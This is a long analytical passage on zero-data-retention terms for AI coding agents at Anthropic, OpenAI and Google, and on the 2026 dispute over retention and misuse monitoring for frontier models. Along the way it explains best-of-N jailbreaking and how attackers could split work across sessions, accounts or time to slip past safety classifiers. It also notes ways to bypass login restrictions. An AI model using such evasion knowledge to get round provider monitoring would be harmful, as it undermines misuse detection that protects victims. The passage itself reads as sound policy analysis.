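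Retention periods may also have affected which transcripts were in the sample. jc-aiwiki reports that the classifiers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in 2026. If so, the transcripts from October 2025 were at least two months old when they were classified, although many accounts had a 30-day retention limit. Anthropic may have kept a research sample for longer, or the transcripts from the early months may have come largely from personal users who had agreed to training and five-year storage. If they did come largely from those users, part of the apparent change over the seven months could be due to a change in whose sessions were available.

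### Stored content, live classifiers and metadata

The reports and studies seldom identify the minimum data needed to reach a finding, so the table lists the least that would probably have been enough. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how the tools work, and the provider has not confirmed them.

| Finding | Data that would probably be enough | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean accounts banned before their first prompt | Account metadata | Stated |
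| Link between a ChatGPT account and a phishing address | Account metadata and outside reports | Stated |
| Speed and volume of GTG-1002's requests | Request metadata | Inferred |
| First warning about GTG-1002 | Live classifier results, linked across sessions | Inferred |
| GTG-1002's targets and the data it took | Stored content | Inferred |
| Discovery of GTG-2002 by threat hunting | Stored content, or stored classifier results | Inferred |
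| Length of turns and rate of approvals | Metadata | Inferred; Jellyfish obtained similar measures |
| Reasons for interruptions, expertise and success | Content, but a model could label it live | Inferred |

Metadata works well for timing and counts, and for finding addresses or accounts the provider already knows to look for. A live classifier can check content without storing it, provided someone has chosen in advance what it should detect. The advantage of stored text is clearest when a new question arises after the session has ended. After Anthropic found GTG-1002, it wanted to know which organisations the group had attacked so it could warn them. If it had started saving text only after the first alert, it would have missed the earlier break-ins unless later requests repeated the earlier text.

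Stored cases also improve the live checks. Anthropic started work on its extortion classifier after investigating GTG-2002, and a finished classifier can protect sessions that nobody stores. Building one requires examples from some accounts, but not everyone's code. This weakens the argument for storing every session, though it doesn't rule out Anthropic's later argument for keeping traffic to its most capable models for 30 days.

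Not storing a customer's sessions is riskier if an attacker could use that customer's account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI API keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key's owner had arranged zero data retention, it would normally have covered the attackers' sessions too. The provider could still have run live checks and noticed unusual traffic, but it would have had few or no transcripts for identifying the other victims.

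## Zero-data-retention agreements for coding agents

The misuse investigations in the previous section relied on text that Anthropic had stored. Some business customers, however, have zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider processes prompts but doesn't store them or the replies afterwards, apart from stated exceptions.

Under standard commercial terms, Anthropic would store the `auth.ts` session from the first section for 30 days. With ZDR, the same text still leaves the developer's machine, but Anthropic should keep none of it after sending the last reply.

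Caching complicates ZDR slightly because the provider saves numbers that the model computed from the prompt. Anthropic holds these numbers in memory until the cache expires. OpenAI may keep them encrypted for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Both companies treat this as compatible with ZDR because they don't save the text. However, someone who obtained the unencrypted numbers could probably reconstruct much of the text.

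### Anthropic's two offerings for Claude Code

In 2025, Anthropic documented one way to get ZDR in Claude Code, which was to use an API key from an organisation with a ZDR agreement. It has since added a separate ZDR offering for Claude Enterprise. The table compares the two as of late 2026.

| | API keys | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Organisations on commercial terms, with Anthropic's approval | "Qualified" Enterprise accounts, with Anthropic's approval |
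| How to get it | Through Anthropic's sales team | Through the sales or account team; the standard plan doesn't include it, and administrators can't turn it on themselves |
| What it covers | Claude Code's model requests and other eligible API features | Claude Code's model requests |
| Features that need storage | Most still work, and store data | Anthropic's servers block them |

Anthropic now calls the first arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer arrangement for its most capable models. Customers can move from API keys to Claude Enterprise and keep ZDR. The main reason to move is that Enterprise administrators can centrally control which add-on servers, permission modes and models developers may use.

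An "organisation" here is an account in Anthropic's system, and one company can have several. Anthropic reviews and enables ZDR separately for each organisation, and every request follows the settings of the organisation whose credentials it carries. A new organisation starts on standard retention. If a company with ZDR buys a start-up and opens a new organisation for its developers, Anthropic will store any sessions they run before the account team enables ZDR there for 30 days. Anthropic asks customers with several organisations to say so when they apply. API customers can check their retention period in their privacy settings, under "Data retention period".

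A single organisation can have both zero data retention (ZDR) and 30-day retention. An administrator can switch one workspace, a subdivision with its own API keys, to 30-day retention to use models that require it. A developer does not have ZDR when using a key from that workspace.

Some customers need ZDR because of a contract. Under US health-privacy law, a company that lets a supplier handle patient records needs a business associate agreement with that supplier. Anthropic's agreement covers Claude Code with an API key only if the organisation has ZDR. On Claude Enterprise, a configuration for health data can replace ZDR, and Anthropic may then store the data under additional safeguards.

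### Features that need storage

Under zero data retention on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic disables features that require it to store prompts or replies. These features may still appear in the terminal, but using them returns an error. Cloud sessions and the `/feedback` command should therefore be unavailable, since each depends on a stored conversation. The survey question about sharing a transcript never appears.

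When an organisation with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement uses API keys, Anthropic blocks few features. Those that need storage usually keep working and store data for their own periods: up to 30 days for code that runs on Anthropic's servers, 29 days for batch jobs, and until deletion or a set expiry date for uploaded files. Claude Code's ordinary work isn't affected, because it runs commands and edits files on the developer's machine, and Anthropic lists tools of that kind as eligible for ZDR. But if a team also submits a nightly batch of code for review through the API, Anthropic will store those prompts for 29 days despite the agreement.

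Neither offering covers the chat products. If a developer whose Claude Code sessions are under ZDR pastes `auth.ts` into claude.ai, Anthropic will keep it for as long as the employer's chat settings allow. Outside services that the agent contacts, such as an issue tracker, also keep data according to their own policies.

ZDR also keeps transcripts out of Anthropic's compliance interface, so an employer that wants logs has to collect them itself. Plaintext transcripts remain on the developer's disk, so a stolen laptop could expose a month of work that Anthropic's servers no longer hold.

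### What Anthropic can still keep

Anthropic runs automated safety classifiers on ZDR traffic and keeps the results. A result might be a category and a score. It contains no source code, but it can show that someone at a company asked about malware, for example.

The API-key arrangement does not cover productivity data if metrics logging is on, so a company that signs a ZDR agreement and keeps Claude Code's default settings still sends usage metrics. A company on the API-key arrangement should also turn off `/feedback`, because Anthropic promises to block storage features automatically only on Claude Enterprise.

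Anthropic may also retain content where the law requires it, so a court order could make the company start storing a customer's sessions. However, the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI did not apply to ZDR customers.

The exception for flagged sessions can expose the most code. If Anthropic's systems flag a session for a possible breach of its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. Claude Code resends the conversation with each request, so a single flagged request can include everything that came before it. Suppose a developer with ZDR runs the `auth.ts` task on September 1, 2026, and then, to test the fix, asks for a script that tries stolen session tokens against the login page. The input to that last request contains both source files and the output of both test runs. If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic could keep all of it until September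 1, 2028, even though it discarded the four earlier requests as they finished.

This affects security teams far more than, say, a team building a shopping site, because security teams routinely write material that resembles an attack. Their sessions may also contain details of unpatched vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags legitimate security work.

### A personal account at a company with ZDR

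A company's ZDR agreement for Claude Enterprise doesn't cover a developer's personal Max plan, even on the same laptop and repository, because requests from the personal account don't carry the company's credentials. If a developer reaches the work account's usage limit and switches to the personal account to finish a task, Anthropic stores that session for 30 days, or for five years if the developer allows model training. The company may notice the personal email address if it collects OpenTelemetry logs, but otherwise it has little chance of finding out.

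Anthropic provides a login restriction to prevent this. For a company on Claude Enterprise, it works as follows:

1. An administrator sets `forceLoginMethod` to `claudeai` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` to the company's organisation ID in the managed settings.
2. Device-management software installs those settings on each laptop. Settings from Anthropic's admin console arrive only after a developer has signed in to the company's organisation, which is too late to stop a first login elsewhere.
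3. If the developer tries to sign in to a personal account, Claude Code reports an error. If that login is already on the machine, Claude Code exits when it starts.
4. Claude Code also refuses to start with an API key from an environment variable, because it can't verify which organisation issued the key.

The organisation check covers claude.ai accounts but not the Claude Console, where customers buy API access. Anthropic acknowledges that the interactive login screen only preselects the required method, so a developer can still log in through the Console, and Claude Code doesn't check which organisation that login belongs to. The command `claude setup-token` can also create a credential in another organisation. These routes take some effort, so the restriction works better against the tired developer in the example than against a determined one.

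The `forceLoginOrgUUID` setting is much less suitable for companies that get ZDR through API keys. When it is set, Claude Code preselects the right organisation on the Console sign-in page but doesn't verify which one the user signs in to. It also rejects API keys in environment variables, even those the company supplied through managed settings, which breaks scripts that depend on them.

A company can close most of these gaps on its own network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how the company's proxy can add a list of approved organisations to each request. Anthropic then rejects credentials, including API keys, from any organisation not on the list. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the list, so the employer could also read every prompt. The method doesn't work when a laptop connects from home without going through the proxy.

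Neither control applies to a computer that the company doesn't manage. PromptArmor, a security vendor, points out that nothing stops an employee from opening an account with a personal email address and uploading internal data to it. The company then relies on its controls over who can copy the repository.

### OpenAI

Besides the abuse-monitoring logs described in the Codex section, OpenAI can store application state, which is data that a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file. Customers approved by OpenAI can choose between two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and replies from the logs but still lets features store the data they need. ZDR also removes prompts and replies from the logs, and it forces the `store` setting on model requests to false, even if the program sets it to true.

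Codex sends its requests to OpenAI's Responses endpoint, which is eligible for ZDR. File uploads, batch jobs, fine-tuning and stored conversations are not eligible and, as with Anthropic's API-key arrangement, may still store data after the customer enables ZDR.

OpenAI warned in an early README that Codex did not support organisations with ZDR, because it depended on stored responses. A later setting, `disable_response_storage`, let users turn that dependence off. On September 5, 2025, OpenAI removed the setting and stopped Codex from storing requests for all users, partly because fetching saved items from the database added delay. OpenAI states in its one-sentence help file, *Zero data retention (ZDR) usage* (2025), that Codex CLI natively supports organisations with ZDR.

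As a result, a developer using Codex in a terminal now gives up very little functionality under zero data retention. Codex keeps the conversation history, including the encrypted reasoning described earlier, and OpenAI retains nothing when it compacts a conversation on its servers with `store` set to false. Developers do lose features that run on OpenAI's servers, chiefly cloud tasks, because these need a stored copy of the work.

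Whether an API key has ZDR depends on its project as well as its organisation. An administrator can let a project inherit the organisation's setting, choose one of the two controls for it, or select "None". A key from a project set to "None" has standard retention, much like an Anthropic key from the wrong workspace. The agreement does not cover a developer who signs in to Codex with a personal ChatGPT account, but an employer can prevent such sign-ins with the workspace restriction described in the first section.

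It is less clear what OpenAI retains for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Admin Setup* lists zero data retention "for the CLI and IDE" among Codex's security features for these customers, but also says that retention follows their ChatGPT Enterprise policies. Vaughan reports that OpenAI's compliance logs contain the text of their Codex prompts and replies, and OpenAI keeps those logs for 30 days. OpenAI may regard the logs as the customer's records and exclude them from its zero-retention promise. A company that needs nothing stored should ask OpenAI specifically about these logs.

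#### Flagged content at OpenAI

OpenAI's exceptions differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's staff can't review ZDR customers' content, although automated systems check each interaction. It also describes Private Safety Processing, a system that checks related interactions together without giving staff access to them.

Zero-data-retention agreements with OpenAI have an exception for images. OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material, and if its classifier detects a possible case, it keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's retention controls. The exception doesn't extend to the rest of the session. US law requires the company to report apparent cases. A developer might attach a screenshot to a Codex prompt to show a broken page, and if the classifier flagged it by mistake, a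 reviewer would see the screenshot.

OpenAI decides whether to retain flagged text customer by customer, rather than applying a general rule like Anthropic's two years. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand, and may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Retention of the customer's other content doesn't change.

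Advance notice helps honest customers, who can move sensitive work elsewhere before OpenAI stores any of it, but it also gives dishonest customers time to stop any misuse. Anthropic can keep the flagged session itself, which is more useful to an investigator but more intrusive when the flag is wrong.

### Google Cloud

Google's version takes more work from the customer. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes ZDR on Vertex AI as an amendment to the data processing agreement, which a customer arranges through its Google Cloud account team. In its 2025 documentation, Google instead described steps that customers had to take themselves:

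- **Caching.** Google cached prompts and replies for up to 24 hours by default. The customer had to turn this off for each project.
- **Abuse monitoring.** Google could log prompts from customers on its standard online terms who had no invoiced billing account. Those customers had to request an exemption.
- **Grounding with Google Search.** Grounding bases the model's answer on search results. Google stored the prompt, any context and the answer for 30 days, and customers could avoid this only by not using the feature.

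The two descriptions are compatible if the contract contains the promise and the settings implement it. A company with the amendment should still check the settings, since a new project could start with caching on.

Grounding is the step developers are most likely to overlook, because Gemini CLI's web search tool uses it. Suppose a developer with a Vertex AI key asks the agent to fix `auth.ts`, and the agent searches for an error message containing an unreleased product's name. Under the 2025 terms, Google would keep that query for 30 days, even with caching off and an exemption from abuse monitoring. An employer that wants ZDR for every request needs to disable the tool.

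IntuitionLabs also mentions a `store` setting on Google's Gemini developer API, which defaults to true. Setting it to false tells Google not to save the interaction for later use, which resembles one half of OpenAI's ZDR. However, Google has separately said that it logs paying customers' prompts to detect misuse, and nothing suggests that the setting stops this logging.

Companies that sign in to Gemini CLI with a Code Assist licence rely instead on Google's statement that it doesn't collect their prompts. The Vertex AI steps don't automatically apply to these companies.

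### Models bought through a cloud company

A ZDR agreement with Anthropic covers only requests for which Anthropic is the data processor. The table shows the situation in late 2026 for customers who buy Claude through another company.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Data processor | How to get ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Under Amazon's terms |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | On request to Anthropic |
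| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Under Google's terms |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | On request to Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Unclear |

Bedrock customers may not need a zero-data-retention agreement. As of 2025, Amazon said that Bedrock didn't store prompts or replies and didn't pass them to the companies that made the models. Customers could turn on logging, which saved the text to their own AWS account.

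Anthropic's documentation is confusing about who controls data retention for Foundry customers. As of May 2026, Anthropic said that Foundry requests went to its own infrastructure, and it still names itself as the data processor. However, its ZDR documentation for Claude Code refers Foundry customers to Microsoft's retention policies. Anthropic offers ZDR on request for the Amazon and Google products in which it is the processor, but makes no such offer for Foundry. A Foundry customer should get written confirmation of which company stores its prompts and which can agree not to store them.

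Developers can also bypass the personal-account controls through a reseller. For example, the login restriction doesn't stop a developer from connecting Claude Code to Bedrock through a private AWS account, provided that no Anthropic API key is on the machine. From version 2.1.285, an administrator can use the `allowedProviders` setting to limit which services Claude Code may connect to. A company that uses Bedrock itself has to allow it, so it must rely on its AWS policies to keep developers in the right account.

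### What each provider can see, and when

The next table assumes that the customer has ZDR, has set it up correctly and uses an ordinary model. "Live" means while the provider is answering the request. The Google column covers Vertex AI under the terms Google published in 2025, with caching off and an exemption from abuse monitoring.

| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
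| Prompts, files and command output in a request | Live | Live | Live |
| The same text afterwards, if nothing is flagged | Never | Never | Never, except for grounded searches (30 days) |
| Cached numbers computed from the text | Until the cache expires | Up to 24 hours | Never |
| Results of safety checks | Afterwards | Apparently afterwards | Not stated |
| Flagged text | Afterwards, for up to 2 years | Never, unless Safety Retention applies | Not stated |
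| Images flagged as suspected child abuse material | Afterwards, under the rule for flagged content | Afterwards, for manual review | Not stated |
| Account, billing and usage records | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards |
| Files that the agent never sent | Never | Never | Never |

As the first row shows, the provider's servers still have to read the customer's text under ZDR, because the model can't process it otherwise. It is therefore wrong to say that the provider "sees nothing". Safety classifiers also read the text, and an intruder in the provider's live systems or an employee with enough access could read it too. A customer that can't accept this needs a model on hardware it controls.

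Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep prompts, so a thief can't later steal them from its storage, a litigant can't demand them, and the provider can't train on them if its policy changes.

Customers also have to take most of this on trust, because a traffic capture can't show whether the server deleted a file such as `auth.ts`. OpenAI's data processing addendum, in force since January 1, 2026, does allow customers one audit a year at their own expense, though OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits (OpenAI, 2025). The addendum covers only personal data, so customers have no audit right under it for a repository that contains none.

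ZDR reduces how much Anthropic stores, even with its exceptions. A company with 200 developers who each run five sessions a day, 250 days a year, produces 250,000 sessions a year. Under 30-day retention, Anthropic would hold about 20,500 of them at any moment. Under ZDR, it would hold about 50 if it flagged one session in 10,000 and kept each of those for the full two years. That flagging rate is invented, but Anthropic would have to flag more than 4 per cent of all sessions before the flagged ones outnumbered those it stores under 30-day retention. The two-year rule also applies to standard customers, so ZDR leaves less on the servers whatever the flagging rate.

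The average understates the risk to the security team, whose few flagged sessions may be the most sensitive ones the company has. For most other customers, practical gaps in coverage are a bigger danger than the exceptions in the contract. A personal login or a key from the wrong workspace removes zero-data-retention protection from every session that uses it, even without a safety flag.

A provider can also narrow ZDR by changing which models it covers. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw models from individual customers, and Anthropic already requires 30-day retention by default for its most capable models. A company with a valid agreement and correct settings may still have to choose between keeping ZDR and using the best model.

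## The 2026 dispute over retention for the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied even to companies that had a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement or bought Claude through a cloud provider. Customers in regulated industries objected, and OpenAI promised to keep ZDR for its own best models. By late November, Anthropic had begun letting some customers store the 30-day record themselves.

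### From the June rule to the December documentation

Anthropic calls the affected models Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a model qualifies if its abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are substantially better than those of earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic gives no test score or other threshold, so it uses its own judgement to decide which models qualify. By November 9, the list contained versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, but no Opus or Sonnet models. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

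Anthropic had been considering a change since at least April 2, when it noted that it had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In an Anthropic report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the change and warned of real risks to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

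The change did not affect most users, because Anthropic already stored their sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits the change to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they used API keys, Claude Code on Claude Enterprise, or Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic said it would not train on the stored data.

But the organisations with ZDR were often the ones least able to accept storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many companies also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their own staff are cleared to read such material, but Anthropic's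 reviewers aren't. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concludes that customers objected to who did the reviewing rather than to being reviewed.

On August 19, OpenAI said it would continue to offer ZDR for its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for automated checks across related requests. It criticised "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, but didn't name Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies in its headline.

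On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the data used for misuse monitoring in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's announcement 13 days earlier may have affected the timing but probably didn't prompt the project. Help Net Security reports that eight members of a group representing large US banks had spent months working on the design with Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, citing CNBC, says Anthropic spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative.

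Some headlines, such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, exaggerated the change. EFS moves the stored data but doesn't remove the requirement to store it. The Stack reported this correctly. It also said that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, but according to Metz, Anthropic still required 30 days of retention in November. Bonifacic (2026) used a more accurate verb in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

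Until EFS is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR. The arrangement covers only customers' internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may offer it to their own business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement.

An early version of EFS came out on November 23. Anthropic's December documentation lists "Legacy ZDR" and "EFS ZDR" as separate arrangements, but the December version of its *Cyber Verification Program* still describes general availability as a future event. Companies must apply for EFS, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the request form doesn't guarantee access.

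"Zero data retention" (ZDR) now has two meanings. Legacy ZDR is the ordinary arrangement described in the previous section. Anthropic says that under EFS ZDR, "not stored" means that Anthropic doesn't store the text, and that "Sealed Safety Data" goes to the customer's own storage. Anthropic doesn't define "Sealed Safety Data" in its retention documentation, but it is presumably an encrypted copy of the prompts and replies.

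The difference matters to a company that chose ZDR so that no central copy of its prompts would exist. With EFS, there is a copy in the company's cloud account, where a thief could steal it, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask the company for it.

### Whether monitoring needs stored text

Anthropic's case for the June rule comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious misuse becomes visible only when a provider examines many requests together.
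2. Finding that misuse requires stored prompts and replies.
3. Anthropic therefore has to store them for a time.

The first premise is well supported. One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is then

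1 − 0.99^*N*

which is about 95 per cent for 300 attempts. A single attempt looks like a minor failure, while 300 in a row are plainly an attack. Anthropic also cites espionage and extortion campaigns, such as those it found in Claude Code in 2025, and stolen company credentials, which are hard to spot unless the provider can compare an account's activity over time.

OpenAI also accepts this premise. It says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as attacks coordinated between accounts, or agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack.

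It is less clear that detection requires the full text. Best-of-N jailbreaking is a poor example for Anthropic's case because, if a live classifier catches most of the failed attempts, its results would show hundreds of flagged requests from one account. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ordinary ZDR.

The case for storing text is stronger when an attacker splits the work into harmless-looking jobs. Suppose one session tests a password on a company's server, a second lists the files there, and a third sorts the files by value. A classifier might give each session a low risk score, and the scores wouldn't show that all three involved the same victim. The monitoring system needs the server's name to connect them, and that name appears in the text.

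A provider could have a model extract such details while it answers each request, store a short summary and discard the rest. In its September announcement, Anthropic argues only against analysing each interaction separately and then immediately discarding the data, and doesn't discuss keeping summaries. A summary of confidential work can itself be confidential, and the model would have to choose details before anyone knows which ones will matter. A reviewer would also find it harder to tell a real attack from a false alarm. These drawbacks are good reasons to prefer full text, but they don't show that it is necessary. Anthropic could strengthen its case by publishing how many attacks it found with stored text that it would have missed with summaries.

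The length of storage is another weak point. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why this should be 30 days. The reason may simply be that 30 days is Anthropic's standard period for commercial customers. A patient attacker can spread work over a longer period. The campaign against Vietnamese targets that Anthropic described in 2025 lasted nine months. If an attacker spread 60 small jobs evenly over that time, a 30-day record would never contain more than about seven.

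The benefit also depends on how many attackers use accounts with ZDR. Anthropic approves customers for ZDR individually, so a criminal who opens a new account would normally be on standard terms, under which Anthropic already stores sessions. The June rule mainly adds coverage of stolen credentials, dishonest employees of approved companies, and access through cloud companies whose services stored nothing by default. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen company credentials, but it doesn't say how often the victims had ZDR.

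Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that Anthropic itself has to hold the text. From the start, the June rule let the stored data stay with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. According to Anthropic's December documentation, Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic was therefore already selling Fable on a platform where its staff couldn't follow up a flag by reading the text in the usual way.

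EFS and PSP take this further by moving the storage to the customer. Both companies have concluded that they need text from more than one request but don't have to hold it themselves. The remaining disagreement is about which customers can use this approach and what the provider should learn when a check finds something.

### The same attack under three arrangements

Suppose an intruder steals a bank developer's login. Over four days, they run 60 short sessions with a coding agent, each for a small job such as testing a password or sorting a list of files. On the fourth day, an automated check connects the sessions.

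The table shows what happens next. The EFS column applies if the bank has turned on all available protections, and the PSP column is based on OpenAI's August description.

| | 30-day retention | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform | In the bank's cloud account | On infrastructure the bank controls; OpenAI was also developing an option to use its own storage |
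| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless the bank supplies its own | The bank | The bank |
| What runs the check | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The bank, with details of the sessions; Anthropic, without the text | The bank, in full; OpenAI, with only a category and severity |
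| Who may read the text | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The bank's staff | The bank's staff; OpenAI only if the bank shares it |
| Who can act | Anthropic | The bank; Anthropic hasn't explained its own role | The bank and OpenAI |

Under 30-day retention, an Anthropic reviewer can open the flagged sessions, identify the targets and warn them. Anthropic can also suspend the account. Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default and that a tamper-proof log records every access. But the reviewer may see the bank's confidential code, and Anthropic can keep flagged text for longer than 30 days.

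With EFS, the alert goes to the bank's security team, which can read the sessions, ask the developer whether the work was theirs, and cancel the stolen login. The team knows the bank's systems much better than Anthropic's reviewers do, and the bank has a strong reason to act because it is the victim. But the bank needs staff to handle the alerts. A company that produces 250,000 sessions a year, as in the previous section's example, would get 25 alerts a year if the software flagged one session in 10,000, or about one every working day if it flagged one in 1,000. Both rates are invented because Anthropic hasn't published one.

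In September, Anthropic said that EFS flags would go directly to the customer, and Help Net Security wrote that nobody at Anthropic would read them. In Metz's November report, Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, said that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't access the related data. Anthropic therefore learns that a check found something at the bank, much as OpenAI does with PSP. OpenAI has said what its signal contains, but Turow's description doesn't specify whether Anthropic learns the type and seriousness of the suspected misuse.

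On enforcement, OpenAI says that it can use the signal to decide whether to act against an account, and that a customer who disagrees can share evidence in an appeal. Turow said that with EFS, the customer decides how to respond, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it would suspend an account because of the alert alone, or how long it would wait if the customer did nothing.

Turow also described the scans as "occasional 15-minute" ones, which presumably refers to how long each scan takes. The interval between scans would be more useful to know, because it determines how long an attack can continue before the next check. Anthropic says the software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, but doesn't say how long the window is.

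#### What a customer has to turn on

EFS has three options, which customers choose separately. The first stores the data in the customer's cloud account, the second encrypts it with the customer's keys, and the third makes the review fully automated. Choosing only the first would not necessarily rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a feature that lets a customer create a key, which Anthropic uses to encrypt certain data it stores. Anthropic can still decrypt that data while the key is active, but loses that ability within about an hour if the customer disables the key. The key covers only data written after it takes effect, and the customer can't later remove or replace it. On Anthropic's API platform, a workspace with such a key has to retain data, so it can't also have Legacy ZDR.

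Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and transfer the data. Turow expects the extra cost to be "immaterial", which seems right for a typical software company. The fifty-request session in the section on employers' logs produced about 13 MB of text, including repetition. If every session were that large, the company with 250,000 sessions a year would produce about 267 GB a month, from roughly 20,500 sessions.

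EFS also makes some features unavailable. Under EFS ZDR, Anthropic's API rejects new batch jobs, and its Managed Agents service, which runs agents on Anthropic's servers, doesn't start sessions. For Covered Models, using a customer-held key turns off structured outputs, which force replies into a fixed format. Other features that need storage may still work and store data with Anthropic, as under Legacy ZDR.

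A more serious question, which Anthropic's December documentation leaves unanswered, is whether the two-year exception for flagged content covers EFS. The documentation lists the exception under a heading that applies it regardless of arrangement. If that includes EFS, a live classifier could flag a request as it passed through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could keep text that EFS is supposed to leave with the customer. That would contradict the purpose of EFS, so Anthropic may not have updated the passage. Customers should have their contract state whether the exception applies.

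### When the attacker works for the customer

Sending the alert to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, and may also work when one employee of an honest company misuses the agent. Companies already monitor staff for this kind of risk, and they can check whether an employee had permission to test a particular system.

That depends on keeping the suspect away from the alerts. An employee who runs the security team could dismiss an alert about their own sessions. A cloud account administrator might try to delete the record before the next scan. Anthropic handles every request, so its software could in principle detect missing entries by comparing the number of requests with the number of records. The word "sealed" also suggests some protection against tampering. But Anthropic hasn't described either safeguard in its announcement.

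If the whole company is dishonest, sending it the alert is useless at best. A front company set up by a criminal group would learn which of its sessions looked suspicious and could change its methods. Anthropic would know there had been an alert but couldn't read the text to see who else was in danger. It could suspend the account without reading anything, but it would risk cutting off an honest company that tests its clients' security.

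PSP has the same problem, even though OpenAI receives a category and severity. OpenAI's appeal process helps somewhat, because an honest company can show its contract with the client, which a criminal group can't do convincingly. A refusal to explain would then count as evidence against the account. But OpenAI still couldn't use the text to warn the victims.

Thirty-day retention by Anthropic is plainly better in this case. How much that matters depends on how well Anthropic and OpenAI vet the companies they let use the alternatives. Banks and large software firms are unlikely to be fronts for attackers, and Anthropic has to confirm each organisation's eligibility for EFS. Most of the attackers in its published reports would probably have failed such a check. Vetting will get harder as EFS reaches smaller and newer companies.

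EFS may also be weaker against an attack that uses several companies' accounts. In arguing for retention, Anthropic stresses the need to compare activity "across time and accounts". If Anthropic holds all the text itself, it can compare sessions that used logins stolen from five companies. With EFS, each company keeps its record in its own cloud account, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its software can compare these records. If it can't, an attacker who divided the work between the five companies might not trigger an alert at any of them. Anthropic could still compare any alerts that did occur, along with metadata such as the times and sizes of requests.

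This tradeoff is reasonable if those companies would otherwise use a competitor's model with ordinary ZDR, since Anthropic would then see none of their sessions. It is harder to justify for companies that would have accepted 30-day retention, though some of them will presumably stay with the standard terms because EFS is optional.

### What changed for Claude Code and Codex

A developer with ZDR won't lose it by accidentally selecting a Fable model in Claude Code. Anthropic says the Fable models aren't the default and that the `best` model setting selects an Opus model. If the organisation can't use Fable, the model menu omits it or shows it as disabled, and the server rejects any request for it.

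To use Fable without EFS or an exemption, the company has to give up ZDR somewhere. The table shows how, based on Anthropic's October and December 2026 documentation.

| How developers reach Claude Code | What the company has to change | Who holds the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| API key, directly or through Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on 30-day retention for a workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Enterprise | The primary owner changes the retention setting, or Anthropic sets up a separate test organisation | Anthropic |
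| Amazon Bedrock | Turn on retention in AWS | Amazon |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Turn on retention in Google Cloud | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Use a separate Azure subscription | Not stated |

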